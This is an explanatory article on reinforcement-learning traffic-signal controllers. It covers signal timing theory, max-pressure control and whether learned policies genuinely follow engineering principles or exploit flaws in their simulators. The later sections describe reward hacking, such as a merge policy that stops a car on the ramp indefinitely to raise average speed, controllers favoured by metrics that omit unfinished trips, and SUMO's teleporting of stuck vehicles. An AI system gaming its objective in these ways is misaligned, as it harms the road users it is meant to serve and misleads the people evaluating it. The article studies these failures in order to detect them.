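# Do Learned Traffic-Signal Controllers Follow Traffic-Engineering Principles or Exploit Their Simulators?

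## How does a reinforcement-learning signal controller work?

Traffic-signal control means deciding which streams of traffic at an intersection get a green light, in what order and for how long. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for this. Over roughly the past decade, many researchers have instead trained neural networks to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Nearly all of this training takes place in traffic simulators, where the trained controllers often beat conventional ones. They may win because they have learned what a good traffic engineer knows about queues and green time, because they exploit differences between simulated and real traffic, or both.

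### Signals and their timing

A movement is a path that road users take through an intersection, such as turning left from the north or walking across the eastern arm. A phase is a set of movements that get green together. Northbound and southbound through traffic can share a phase, but northbound and eastbound through traffic cannot, because their paths cross. The term is narrower for many American controllers, where each numbered phase serves one movement and two compatible phases run at the same time. A cycle is one run through all the phases. The split is the part of the cycle that one phase gets, including the yellow and red that end it. In a 90-second cycle, a phase with a 30-second split might show 25 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of red.

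In those last seconds, the yellow warns drivers that their green is over, and the red clearance interval, often called all-red, gives vehicles already inside the intersection time to leave before conflicting traffic starts. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), computes both from the movement of a single car. On a level road the yellow lasts *t* + *v*/(2*a*), where *t* is the driver's reaction time, *v* the approach speed and *a* a comfortable deceleration. The red clearance lasts (*W* + *L*)/*v*, the time a car of length *L* needs to cross an intersection of width *W*. At 30 miles per hour and a width of 70 feet, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds and the red clearance 2.0.

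Every change of phase loses time because nobody moves at full rate for most of the change interval, and the first few drivers in the next queue need a moment to react and accelerate. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) calls the sum of these losses over a cycle the lost time. Once a queue is moving, it discharges at a steady rate called the saturation flow.

A minimum green keeps a phase from ending too soon after it begins. Drivers expect a green to last, and an FHWA handbook warns that setting the minimum too low risks rear-end crashes. Typical minimums range from 2 to 5 seconds for left turns to 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on fast main roads. Where pedestrians have no push button, the green must also last long enough for them to cross. The handbook cites simulations by Lin in which delay was lowest with minimum greens under 4 seconds, but delay does not measure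 the crash risk that longer minimums on fast roads help reduce.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, also called pre-timed control, engineers use past traffic counts to set the cycle length, the order of phases and the length of each green in advance. They often prepare several plans for different times of day. Such a signal is cheap and predictable, and it has no detectors that could fail, but it cannot respond when traffic differs from what engineers planned for.

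Actuated control uses detectors, which can be wire loops in the road surface or cameras and radar above it. A vehicle that reaches a detector on red places a call for its phase. After the phase's minimum green time, each new arrival extends the green by a few seconds. The green ends when the gap between arrivals grows too long (called gapping out) or when it reaches a set maximum while other traffic is waiting (called maxing out). A fully actuated controller can skip a phase that has no call.

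Adaptive control also keeps recalculating the timing plan. SCOOT and SCATS, two widely deployed systems, use detector data and models of traffic flow to adjust the cycle length, the splits and the offsets (the timing differences between neighbouring signals). A learned controller is adaptive too, but nobody writes down its traffic model or its decision rule.

### One decision, step by step

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example for a single four-armed intersection. At each decision point, the controller receives a list of numbers, called the state, which gives the number of vehicles in each approach lane and how long each current green has lasted. Other designs add queue lengths, waiting times or speeds. Queue length depends on how a queue is defined. *VissimRL* (Chang, Huang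 and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for training signal controllers, describes a queue as the vehicles moving below a low speed threshold, such as 5 kilometres per hour.

The controller then picks an action, which in Kwesiga and colleagues' design is one of eight permitted pairs of movements to serve next. Some of the eight may be unavailable because a green has not yet reached its minimum length or a clearance interval is running. An action mask, a filter between the network and the signal, removes these forbidden choices before the program draws one. Designs differ in how much freedom they give the controller. Chang and colleagues distinguish controllers that choose any phase as the next one, controllers that only keep the current phase or switch to the next in a predefined order, and controllers that set the length of a green before it starts. Controllers that can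 choose any phase need not follow a cycle. In *CROSS* (2026), a framework for large road networks, for example, they can skip any unneeded phase.

The controller normally does not control the yellow light. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced a widely available test environment that inserts yellow automatically whenever the phase changes. By default, the controller makes a decision every 10 seconds, and a phase change takes up the first 3. A controller that switched at every opportunity would therefore show green for only 7 of every 10 seconds. This lost time lowers the controller's score, so the controller can learn to account for it without an explicit rule.

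That score is the reward, a number that arrives after each action. For Kwesiga and colleagues it is

$$r^t = -\sum_{v \in V} \frac{d_v^t}{d_{max}}$$

where $d_v^t$ is the delay of vehicle *v* at time *t*, the sum runs over all vehicles on the approaches, and $d_{max}$ is a scaling constant of 300 seconds. Ten vehicles that have each lost 30 seconds give a reward of −1. The minus sign turns "less delay" into "more reward".

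The choice of reward matters a good deal, and it varies between studies. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, cite a survey of 160 papers in which 30% based the reward on queue lengths, 13% on delay, 9% on waiting time and 4% on throughput (the number of vehicles that get through). Others use pressure, the difference between the queue waiting to enter and the queue on the road ahead, which comes from an older rule called max-pressure control. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) describes a very crude reward, +1 when throughput rises after an action and −1 when it falls, and reports that it worked better than rewards that use the performance measures directly.

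Summing delay over vehicles also gives busier movements more weight. Under one demand pattern, Kwesiga and colleagues found that two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays under the learned controller than under actuated control. They suggest that small movements may get less priority because the reward counts total delay. If so, the controller was following its reward when it made these turns wait longer.

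### How the score changes the policy

The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. At the start of training it is close to random. The simulator runs an episode, such as one hour of traffic, while the program records the states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm then uses these records to adjust the policy, and the simulator resets the roads for the next episode.

The adjustment is harder than it sounds, because the best action now may not be the one with the best reward now. Switching the signal costs a few seconds at once and pays off only later, when a long queue has cleared. Value-based learning handles this by estimating a Q-value for each action, the total reward to expect from taking that action in the present state and acting as well as possible from then on. Chen and colleagues define it as

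$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, and *s′* is a state that may follow, weighted by its probability. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action *a′* in *s′*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

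Suppose that keeping the current green brings a reward of −8 and leads to a state worth −300, while switching brings −12 and leads to a state worth −250. With γ at 0.99, keeping has a Q-value of −8 − 297 = −305, and switching has a Q-value of −12 − 247.5 = −259.5. The controller switches, although the immediate reward is worse. A discount factor of 0.99 is common in this field. With one decision every 10 seconds, it gives a reward nearly 17 minutes away more than a third of the weight of an immediate one.

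Nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, and most methods don't try to estimate them. Early programs kept a table with one estimate for each combination of state and action. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. After each step, the algorithm compares the network's old estimate with the sum of the reward it received and the discounted best estimate for the new state, then adjusts the network to bring the two closer. Over many thousands of steps, the estimates for earlier decisions come to reflect their distant consequences.

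Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the program draws one, and the algorithm makes actions that turned out well more likely and the others less so. "Well" needs a yardstick, since on a busy road every reward is negative. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The actor chooses, and the critic estimates *V*(*s*), the total reward to expect from a state. The yardstick is the advantage:

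$$Adv(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The advantage is positive when an action leads to a better result than the critic predicted. Kwesiga and colleagues use a popular actor-critic method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). To keep training stable, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value in one update. Kwesiga and colleagues set this fraction to 20%.

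With several intersections, researchers usually give each its own controller, which may exchange information with its neighbours. The learning loop stays the same, but each controller must now also cope with the others' choices.

### The simulator supplies the traffic

Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller in episodes of one hour of simulated traffic. The reward levelled off before about 500 episodes when the controller trained on one demand pattern, and after about 1,250 when it trained on three. Continuing to 5,000 episodes brought no significant gain. Those 5,000 hours equal about seven months of continuous traffic, much of it under a controller that was still poorly trained. No city would allow this at a real intersection, so the field depends on simulators.

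Most simulators used to train these controllers are microscopic, meaning that they model every vehicle separately. Macroscopic simulators instead treat traffic as a flow with a density and an average speed. At each time step of a second or less, a microscopic simulator computes each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the vehicles around it. This calculation is called the car-following model. Other rules determine whether the vehicle changes lane and how it responds to the signal. The simulator then moves all vehicles forward, adds new arrivals and removes those that have left.

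Researchers have mostly trained signal controllers in freely available simulators such as SUMO and CityFlow. SUMO, an open-source simulator developed by the German Aerospace Center, is the usual choice in academic research. CityFlow was released in 2019 specifically for reinforcement learning, and according to Chen and colleagues it runs about 20 times as fast as SUMO but simulates much simpler traffic. Several US state transport departments have adopted Vissim, a commercial simulator, in their guidelines, but it is much rarer in this research, partly because its programming interface is complex. In one test set-up, Chang and colleagues ran Vissim at ten steps per simulated second, so an hour of traffic took 36,000 steps. They consider its driver behaviour more realistic than that of SUMO or CityFlow, though they were also presenting a tool built on Vissim.

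The learning algorithm's only source of information about traffic is the simulator, which supplies the states, the rewards and usually the final score. The measure of delay can also depend on what the simulator outputs. SUMO does not report vehicle delay directly, so Kwesiga and colleagues used its "time loss" output instead.

In their main result, the learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with actuated control with optimised timings. That baseline is harder to beat than the fixed-time plans many papers use. But the test used a demand pattern from the controller's training and a hypothetical intersection, where drivers followed SUMO's default settings, which nobody had calibrated against a real street. The researchers also optimised the actuated timings in Synchro, a separate signal-timing program, before loading them into SUMO, while the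 learned controller trained for thousands of simulated hours with the same simulated drivers used to test it. Its lead may therefore come partly from better traffic management and partly from fitting its timings to SUMO. Average delay can't separate the two, because it falls whether a controller releases each queue at the right moment or times its greens to a habit that only the simulated drivers have.

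## What would following traffic-engineering principles look like?

To find out why a controller's average delay is low, an engineer has to look at which queues it serves, whom it keeps waiting and how often it changes phase. Signal-timing principles help with this only if a policy's behaviour can satisfy or violate them. For example, anyone with a record of the signals and queues can count violations of "Don't give green to cars whose exit road is full", whereas "Manage queues well" is too vague to check.

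| Principle | Statement about behaviour | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Queue management | Each phase gets green in proportion to its demand | One approach overflows while another has green to spare |
| Queue management | Traffic waits if its exit road is full | A green during which nobody can move |
| Queue management | Every approach with waiting traffic gets green within a set time | A car on a side street waits indefinitely |
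| Modal balance | Delay counts per person | Eight cars go ahead of a full bus |
| Modal balance | Pedestrians get a walk signal within a set time, and enough time to cross | Someone is still in the road when cross traffic starts |
| Phase sequencing | The signal changes only when the gain outweighs the lost time | The signal alternates between two similar queues at every decision |
| Phase sequencing | Every change includes the full clearance intervals | A conflicting green starts early |
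| Phase sequencing | Phases follow an order that road users can anticipate | The signal passes over the phase drivers expect, although cars are waiting for it |

Some of these statements have official standards behind them. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD) is the US national standard for signs, markings and signals. FHWA (2026) replaced its December 2023 text with a revision dated December 2025, and some states publish their own versions. The manual separates standards, worded with "shall", from guidance ("should") and options ("may"). A policy that breaks a "shall" is unusable no matter how little delay it causes, but it can depart from a "should" if there is a good reason. The statements about queues come mostly from traffic theory, and several can't be tested until someone sets a number, such as the longest acceptable wait.

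### Dividing the green time

How much green a movement needs depends on its flow ratio, which is its arrival flow divided by its saturation flow. Where several movements share a phase, the one with the highest ratio determines the phase's needs. Engineers add up these critical ratios over all phases and call the sum *Y*. In 1958 F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published a formula for the cycle length that roughly minimises average delay at a single intersection:

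$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

Here *L* is the lost time per cycle in seconds. Suppose a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a side street 300, each with a saturation flow of 1,800, and *L* is 10. The flow ratios are 0.5 and 0.167, so *Y* is 0.667 and the cycle should last 20/0.333 = 60 seconds. That leaves 50 seconds of effective green, the part of the cycle in which traffic can flow at full rate. Dividing it in proportion to the flow ratios gives the main road 37.5 seconds and the side street 12.5.

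With these greens the main road can carry 1,125 vehicles an hour and the side street 375, so both run at 80% of capacity, which is what serving demand in proportion means. Green time is divided in proportion to flow ratios rather than vehicle counts. If the main road had two lanes and a saturation flow of 3,600 vehicles an hour, its flow ratio would fall to 0.25, and the greens should be split 3 to 2 instead of 3 to 1.

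The formula also implies that a signal should change less often as traffic gets heavier. If both flows in the example grow by a fifth, *Y* rises to 0.8 and the cycle to 100 seconds. Short cycles waste a large share of the time on phase changes, which matters little in light traffic but a lot when the intersection is nearly full. Even if a learned controller follows no cycle, an engineer can measure the share of green time it gives each phase and the average time between successive main-road greens, then check whether both change in the right direction when demand changes.

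Webster's formula works only for steady average flows that the engineer knows in advance. It treats the intersection in isolation and does nothing to prevent spillback.

### Taking the road ahead into account

Max-pressure control does include the next road. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, describe the basic procedure. At each decision, the controller computes a weight for every movement from a road *l* to a road *m*:

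$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\,x(m,p)$$

The first term is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. The second is the queue on the exit road, where *r*(*m*,*p*) is the average share of vehicles on *m* that continue to road *p*. The controller multiplies each weight by the movement's saturation flow, adds up the results for each phase and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

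Suppose two phases serve one movement each, with equal saturation flows. In the first, 12 cars are waiting to enter a road that already has a queue of 10, all going straight on. In the second, 6 cars are waiting to enter an empty road. A rule that serves the longest queue gives the first phase a green light. Max-pressure control subtracts the downstream queue from the upstream queue, which gives pressures of 2 and 6, so it chooses the second phase. The reasoning is that moving a car from one long queue to another achieves little, since it will soon have to wait again.

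The same preference underlies the rule's main theorem, which concerns stability. A network is stable if its average total queue stays below some finite limit in the long run, so that vehicles leave as fast as they arrive. The theorem shows that max-pressure control keeps the network stable without knowing the demand in advance, as long as that demand lies strictly within what some signal control could handle.

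The proof follows the sum of the squared queue lengths. Moving one car in the first phase changes this sum from 12² + 10² = 244 to 11² + 11² = 242, a reduction of 2. Moving one in the second changes it from 36 to 5² + 1² = 26, a reduction of 10. Max-pressure control picks the phases that push the sum down hardest, and the proof shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \;\middle|\; X(t)\right] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

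where |*X*|² is the sum of squares, |*X*| measures the size of the queues, and *k* and ε are positive constants. Once |*X*| exceeds *k*/ε, the sum of squares shrinks on average, so the queues can't keep growing. But *k*/ε may be a very large number of cars. Stability is a much weaker property than low delay.

The theorem also assumes a simplified road network. Arrivals and turning choices vary randomly around fixed averages, and every turning movement has its own queue, so a car waiting to turn left never blocks one going straight on. Cars reach the next queue within one time step, queues take up no space, and changing phase takes no time. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved an early version in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012). That version also requires the traffic state at each step to be independent of the others and follow the same distribution.

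The last two simplifications in the network model matter most for signals. Suppose 30 cars are waiting to enter a road that is full with 20 cars. Their pressure is 30 minus 20, or 10, while 6 cars waiting to enter an empty road have a pressure of 6, so the original rule gives green to the cars that cannot move. The model also ignores lost time, so it overstates capacity. If two conflicting movements each have a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, the theorem covers any combined demand below 1,800. But a controller that changed phase every 10 seconds and lost 5 seconds each time could carry only 900.

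Levin (2023), in *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing*, considered it unknown whether the mathematical guarantees hold in realistic traffic, though he found simulation results mostly favourable. A few researchers had already removed some of the assumptions behind these guarantees, and others have done so since. In 2019, Li and Jabari proved stability for a version that accounts for limited space on roads inside the network and gives more weight to vehicles near the intersection. They still assumed unlimited queue space on entry roads, and proved that the queues there stay bounded. Other versions divide each queue by the space available for it, which gives a movement into a full road a weight of zero or less.

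Anyone testing a learned policy can therefore use the 12-against-6 case, but should be careful about treating max-pressure control as correct everywhere. A weaker condition is easier to defend. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2020) calls a controller regulatable if increasing any one traffic variable always moves a phase's priority in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. For queues, this means that adding a car to an approach can't raise its priority in light traffic and lower it in heavy traffic. The definition allows either direction, so a controller that gave longer queues less priority would also pass. A test of queue management therefore has to require that adding waiting cars never lowers the priority of their own phase.

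Even that doesn't protect small movements. Two cars on a side street may never outweigh a steady flow on the main road. A reward that sums delay can work against light traffic, as it did with the left turns of 60 vehicles an hour in Kwesiga and colleagues' study. Liu and Gayah met this problem in a max-pressure controller that used only the delay from the latest time step. In 2023 they changed the measure for waiting vehicles to all the delay those vehicles had accumulated on the road. One car that has waited for 60 seconds then counts for more than six cars that have waited for 5 seconds each. Robbennolt and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by setting a maximum number of decisions between two greens for the same phase.

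### Counting people

Most rewards count vehicles, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as one car, and eight cars carrying a total of 12 people go ahead of it. If the reward counted people, the bus would go first. *OCC-MP* (2024) is a max-pressure method that gives priority to public transport and other vehicles with many occupants. Its stability proof for isolated intersections assumes that exit roads never fill. Al Asif and colleagues describe a related design, Transit-MP, that counts passengers on the approach but not on the exit road, because a full bus takes up no more space than an empty one.

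How much weight each type of vehicle should get is partly a political choice, so a city has to decide what balance it wants before anyone can judge whether a controller achieves it. Riehl and colleagues designed a controller that weights vehicles by their emissions, which gives trucks and buses much more weight than cars. It reduced both pollution and total travel time in simulation, but they pointed out that it gives better service to vehicles that pollute more and might encourage their use.

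Pedestrians are harder to handle with weights, because a crossing time that is too short is unsafe however low the average delay is. Caltrans' *Chapter 4I. Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) gives California's guidance that the walk signal should last at least 7 seconds, or as little as 4 where few people cross. The guidance also calls for enough clearance time for someone who steps off the kerb as the walk signal ends to cross at 3.5 feet per second. A steady hand is mandatory for at least the last 2 seconds before conflicting traffic starts.

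A plan that looks ideal for cars may not allow for these times. If the main road in the worked example is 70 feet wide, pedestrians need 7 seconds of walk and 20 seconds of clearance to cross it, or 27 seconds in total. They cross while the side street has green, but the side street's phase lasts only 17.5 seconds, including its half of the lost time. Extending that phase to 27 seconds within the 60-second cycle leaves the main road 28 seconds of effective green and a capacity of 840 vehicles an hour, below its demand of 900. Keeping the 3-to-1 ratio of main-road to side-street green would require greens of 66 and 22 seconds and a 98-second cycle, so most people would wait longer. Where older or disabled people often cross, Caltrans recommends considering a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second, which adds another 5 seconds.

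A push button avoids part of this conflict, because the signal then needs the long phase only when somebody wants to cross. The conflict remains, though less visibly, where there are no pedestrian signals. WisDOT's *Part 4 Highway Traffic Signals*, Wisconsin's version of the national standard, permits pedestrians to cross on a circular green unless another signal directs otherwise. If the green lasts only 5 seconds because two cars are waiting, a pedestrian may start a crossing that takes 20 seconds.

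A fixed 60-second cycle with 7 seconds of walk limits a pedestrian's wait for the walk signal to 53 seconds. A controller that chooses its phases freely has no such limit unless its designer adds one, and its reward leaves out any pedestrian the detectors miss.

### When and in what order to change phase

A signal change is needless if its lost time outweighs the benefit to the traffic it serves. Liu and Gayah added this comparison to max-pressure control by reducing the saturation flow of each red phase. If decisions come every 10 seconds and a change loses 5 of them, a red phase can use only half the interval, so the controller halves its pressure. A green phase with a pressure of 6 then stays green until another phase's pressure exceeds 12. Without this adjustment, a controller with two queues of similar length may alternate between them and spend half its time on changes.

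Hsieh and colleagues made the advantage required for a phase change depend on the lost time and on the pressure at the last change, and proved that the stability theorem still holds when changes take time. A sound policy should keep the current phase when the alternatives are about equally good, and switch less readily if the clearance intervals get longer.

Clearance intervals aren't open to this kind of trade-off. According to FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals*, a yellow that is too short may leave drivers unable to stop safely, so they run the red unintentionally, while one that is too long encourages drivers to treat it as more green. In a simulation without crashes, a controller could reduce delay by cutting yellow and all-red time. Most designs don't let the policy set these intervals, so a correct yellow doesn't show that the policy has learned anything.

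Choosing a phase order means trading off efficiency and predictability. Al Asif and colleagues warn that free phase selection can produce changes drivers don't expect and force them to brake abruptly, but in the studies they review, it generally gives lower delay than a fixed order. Barman and Levin compared free selection with two fixed-order versions, and free selection had the lowest average delay in most cases. The fixed order that skipped phases with no waiting vehicles generally came closer to that delay than the one that served every phase. Conventional actuated signals also skip empty phases, so a skip alone doesn't violate the principle. Skipping a phase that has cars waiting is a stronger sign of a violation.

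Average delay doesn't measure whether drivers were surprised, so training on delay alone doesn't reward a controller for keeping signal phases in a predictable order. If the controller is free to change the order, we should expect it to do so when that reduces delay.

### A learned controller that matches the formula

*Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest theoretical link between learned control and signal-timing theory. Its controller, LIT, receives only the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase. It keeps the phase or moves to the next in a fixed order, and its reward is minus the total queue length. Zheng and colleagues argue that this design is enough to learn the best possible timing under steady traffic.

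The first step of the argument connects queues with travel time. A car that stands still for one second adds 1 to the total queue during that second and one second to its own delay. If three cars wait for 10 seconds, both the summed queue and the summed delay come to 30. For a fixed group of *N* vehicles that pass through in a period of length τ, the average travel time is therefore

$$\bar{T} = \frac{\tau\,\bar{q}}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

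where *q̄* is the average total queue, *l* the length of the road and μ the speed of a car that meets no obstruction. The last term doesn't depend on the signal, so minimising the summed queue also minimises travel time.

Second, if vehicles arrive in each lane at a constant rate and leave at a constant rate on green, the controller needs to observe only the current vehicle counts and the phase. These determine the next counts, and the controller can work out both rates by watching the counts change. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the controller can learn the optimal policy.

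In a SUMO simulation of a four-armed intersection, with 550 vehicles per lane per hour arriving uniformly, LIT achieved almost the same travel time as a classical timing formula and did better than the other controllers in the comparison. This is good evidence that a network can learn sensible timings without being given a formula, at least where the right answer is known.

The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, though. It requires a discount factor of exactly 1, so that later delays count in full. It counts only standing vehicles as delayed and ignores the time cars lose while braking and accelerating. Its equations for the next state omit yellow time and slow starts, although the experiment included 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red after each green. The proof also establishes only that the optimal policy is available to a controller, not that training will find it.

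Zheng and colleagues' own experiments illustrate that last gap. When they gave LIT queue lengths in addition to vehicle counts, average travel time rose from 31.7 to 37.9 seconds. The controller could have ignored the queue lengths, so adding them can't have made the best possible policy worse, but training still produced a worse one.

Zheng and colleagues calculate the classical optimum as *C* = *L*/(1 − *Y*), which omits the factor of 1.5 and the additional 5 seconds in Webster's formula. For the worked intersection, this gives a cycle of 30 seconds instead of 60. The shorter cycle is better when arrivals are perfectly even, with an average delay of about 9 seconds against 12, but it leaves no spare capacity. When arrivals vary from cycle to cycle, a busy cycle leaves some cars behind, and later cycles have no room to clear them. Matching this formula therefore shows that a controller has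 solved the case of steady arrivals, which is the easiest one.

For varying traffic, Zheng and colleagues offer experiments instead of a proof. They replayed recorded traffic from two Chinese cities and Los Angeles in SUMO, and LIT had the lowest travel time at all 12 intersections. At one Los Angeles intersection, its average travel time was 42 seconds, compared with 248 for the formula. That gap is weaker evidence of traffic-engineering knowledge than it looks, because a timing plan computed from traffic volumes is a weak baseline when volumes change quickly, and LIT kept learning during the test.

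A further experiment removed this advantage. Zheng and colleagues trained one version on the first day's traffic at an intersection, froze it and ran it on the second day. It did well until the volume changed abruptly at about 19:00, and then ended in a traffic jam. The version that kept learning handled the same traffic, so the intersection had enough capacity. If the frozen controller had learned a general rule for dividing green time according to the queues, it should have coped better. It seems more likely that it had learned responses suited to the first day's volumes. This was one evening at one intersection, but it shows why agreement with a textbook in steady traffic can't establish that a controller follows the textbook's principle.

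### Why a departure is not yet a fault

A controller may break a rule because two principles conflict. At the 70-foot crossing, any method of setting the signal must trade a short cycle against enough time for pedestrians. Remedies for one problem can also create another. Dividing queues by the available space helps prevent spillback, but it gives 10 cars on a road for 20 five times the weight of 10 cars on a road for 100. Gregoire and colleagues pointed out that in light traffic this gives short roads more green than they need. They proposed a curve that treats all roads alike when they are nearly empty and raises the pressure steeply only as a road fills up. It would therefore be sensible for a learned policy to ignore road length in light traffic and respond to it in heavy traffic, even though the policy would look inconsistent next to a rule that always adjusts for length or one that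 never does.

The rules may also perform worse than a learned policy. Wang and colleagues started from a max-pressure controller with a threshold for changing phase, and used the learning algorithm PPO to adjust how it weighs vehicles and when it switches. Compared with Li and Jabari's controller, the version without learning reduced total delay by about 10% and the learned version by about 44%. The learned curves stay within a structure that traffic engineers can recognise, so a controller can depart from the hand-made settings and still follow the principle. However, these results also come from SUMO, and part of the gain could come from fitting the curves to its simulated drivers.

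A departure from traffic-engineering principles needs to be explained by traffic the controller could observe. Suppose a controller holds a green for an approach where nobody is waiting. If its detectors have picked up a group of 15 cars a few seconds away, keeping the green saves all of them a stop, as it would on a real street. If no cars are coming and the score still improves, the reward or the simulator is the more likely explanation.

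## What can a controller exploit in a traffic simulator?

If a controller keeps an empty road on green and still scores well, the cause may be the simulator, the reward or the evaluation metric. A simulator artifact is something that happens in the simulation but not on a real street, such as a stuck car jumping past a traffic jam. Reward misspecification means that the objective favours bad traffic, so the controller would behave badly on a real street too. A flawed evaluation metric distorts only the reported result. For example, the controller may have trained on a sound reward, but the published average leaves out the people it kept waiting.

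These flaws need different fixes. A more realistic simulation keeps a controller from benefiting from an artifact, but a controller with a misspecified reward will still do the wrong thing in it. Researchers can correct a flawed metric and recalculate it from the same simulated traffic, without retraining the controller.

### Trips that never finish

A metric that counts only finished trips can be very misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. In one hour, 900 cars use a main road and take 60 seconds each, and 300 cars use a side road and take 90 seconds each. The average is (900 × 60 + 300 × 90)/1,200 = 67.5 seconds. Another controller holds the side road on red for the whole hour, so main-road cars never stop and take only 40 seconds each. The metric leaves out the side-road cars because they never finish their trips, so the average falls to 40 seconds, an apparent improvement of 41%.

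If the side-road cars arrived evenly over the hour, they have waited an average of 1,800 seconds by the end of it. Including those waits brings the average across all 1,200 cars to (900 × 40 + 300 × 1,800)/1,200 = 480 seconds, which is still rising because the side-road cars are still waiting.

Whether a controller would learn to do this depends on its reward. Kwesiga and colleagues penalise the delay of every vehicle on the approaches, so a permanent red would incur a large penalty. *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alemzadeh, Moslemi and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that adds up waiting only for the vehicles that pass through the intersection in the seconds after each action. Read literally, the formula never penalises the wait of a car that doesn't get through. The paper also describes its overall measure as the waiting time of all vehicles, so the program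 may count more than the formula does.

Their results fit both readings. At the largest of their three intersections, with traffic concentrated on the east-west road, total waiting was 123 minutes under the learned controller and 225 under a fixed-time plan. With equal traffic in all directions, it was 229 minutes under the learned controller and 139 under the fixed-time plan. A controller that divides green time in proportion to demand should do best when demand is uneven, but so should one that gives the quiet road too little green, if the cars held there are left out of the total. Separate waiting times for each direction would distinguish the two.

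### Objectives that favour bad traffic

A clear traffic example of reward misspecification involves a policy that controls a car rather than a signal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used Flow, a simulator that extends SUMO, to train a policy that controls the acceleration of a car joining a highway from an on-ramp. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The goal was short commutes, but the policy was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp indefinitely.

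Stopping a merging car can raise the average speed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 19 highway cars travel at 20 metres per second, but slow to 18 when another car merges at 15. The average speed of all 20 cars is then 17.85. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 19 × 20/20 = 19, even though the stopped driver never reaches their destination. A car parked on a real ramp would raise the average speed for the same reason, so the trick doesn't depend on a quirk of the simulator.

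Average speed seemed a sensible objective because it usually correlates with short commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true objective under a chosen base policy, in this case one that drives like a human. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a worse result on the true objective than the base policy achieved. For a signal, the base policy could be well-tuned actuated control, and the true objective could be everyone's delay, including unfinished trips.

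Pan and colleagues tried nine misspecified rewards across traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar treatment and a video game, and only five of them lowered the true score. They distinguish rewards that put the wrong weights on the right goals, rewards that substitute one measure for another, as in the on-ramp case, and rewards that monitor only part of the system.

One documented case in signal control comes from *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023), which compared several rewards for reducing CO2 emissions at a simulated intersection. Rewarding the controller for less braking did not reduce emissions. During training, episodes with a better braking score tended to have higher emissions (rank correlation 0.505), probably because cars standing in a queue don't brake but their engines still run. Rewarding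 speed worked much better, and an equal mix of queue length and braking gave the lowest emissions.

The same experiment shows that the reward isn't to blame for every bad result. Schumacher and colleagues trained one controller directly on CO2 emissions, but traffic still emitted more CO2 under it than under the controller trained on speed. Its reward matched the goal exactly, so the problem was in the learning. The controller settled on a mediocre policy after one episode and stopped improving.

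It can be hard to tell whether a controller is exploiting its simulator, as a study of a notoriously congested road network in Bangkok shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent under Partial Observability for Traffic Light Control*, Horsuwan and Aswakul (2019) rewarded throughput and penalised queues, but counted only the three detection zones nearest the intersection on each approach. Their controllers kept the queue on one road, Surasak, below 300 metres and let the queue on another, South Sathorn, grow beyond 500 metres. Horsuwan and Aswakul point out that traffic police do the same, using South Sathorn to hold back cars that would otherwise feed a gridlock. However, the controllers also received no penalty for cars queuing beyond the third zone. This doesn't explain why they chose South Sathorn over the other roads, so it remains plausible that they were holding cars back as the police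 do. Retraining them with a reward that counted the whole queue would show whether the choice depends on the cut-off.

### Stuck cars that jump ahead

SUMO moves vehicles that have been stuck for too long, which its users call teleporting. According to SUMO's documentation, the rule applies to a vehicle at the front of the queue at an intersection. The simulator times how long the vehicle's speed stays below 0.1 metres per second and resets the timer when the vehicle moves faster. If the time exceeds a limit, 300 seconds by default, SUMO treats this as gridlock and moves the vehicle to the next free road section on its route.

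If that section has no room, the vehicle goes into a buffer outside the network, where it is invisible. SUMO calculates how long the vehicle would need to cross the section at the average speed, then tries to put it back one section further on. It repeats this until it succeeds or the route ends. Some outputs count teleports, but the one that records vehicle positions omits vehicles in the buffer.

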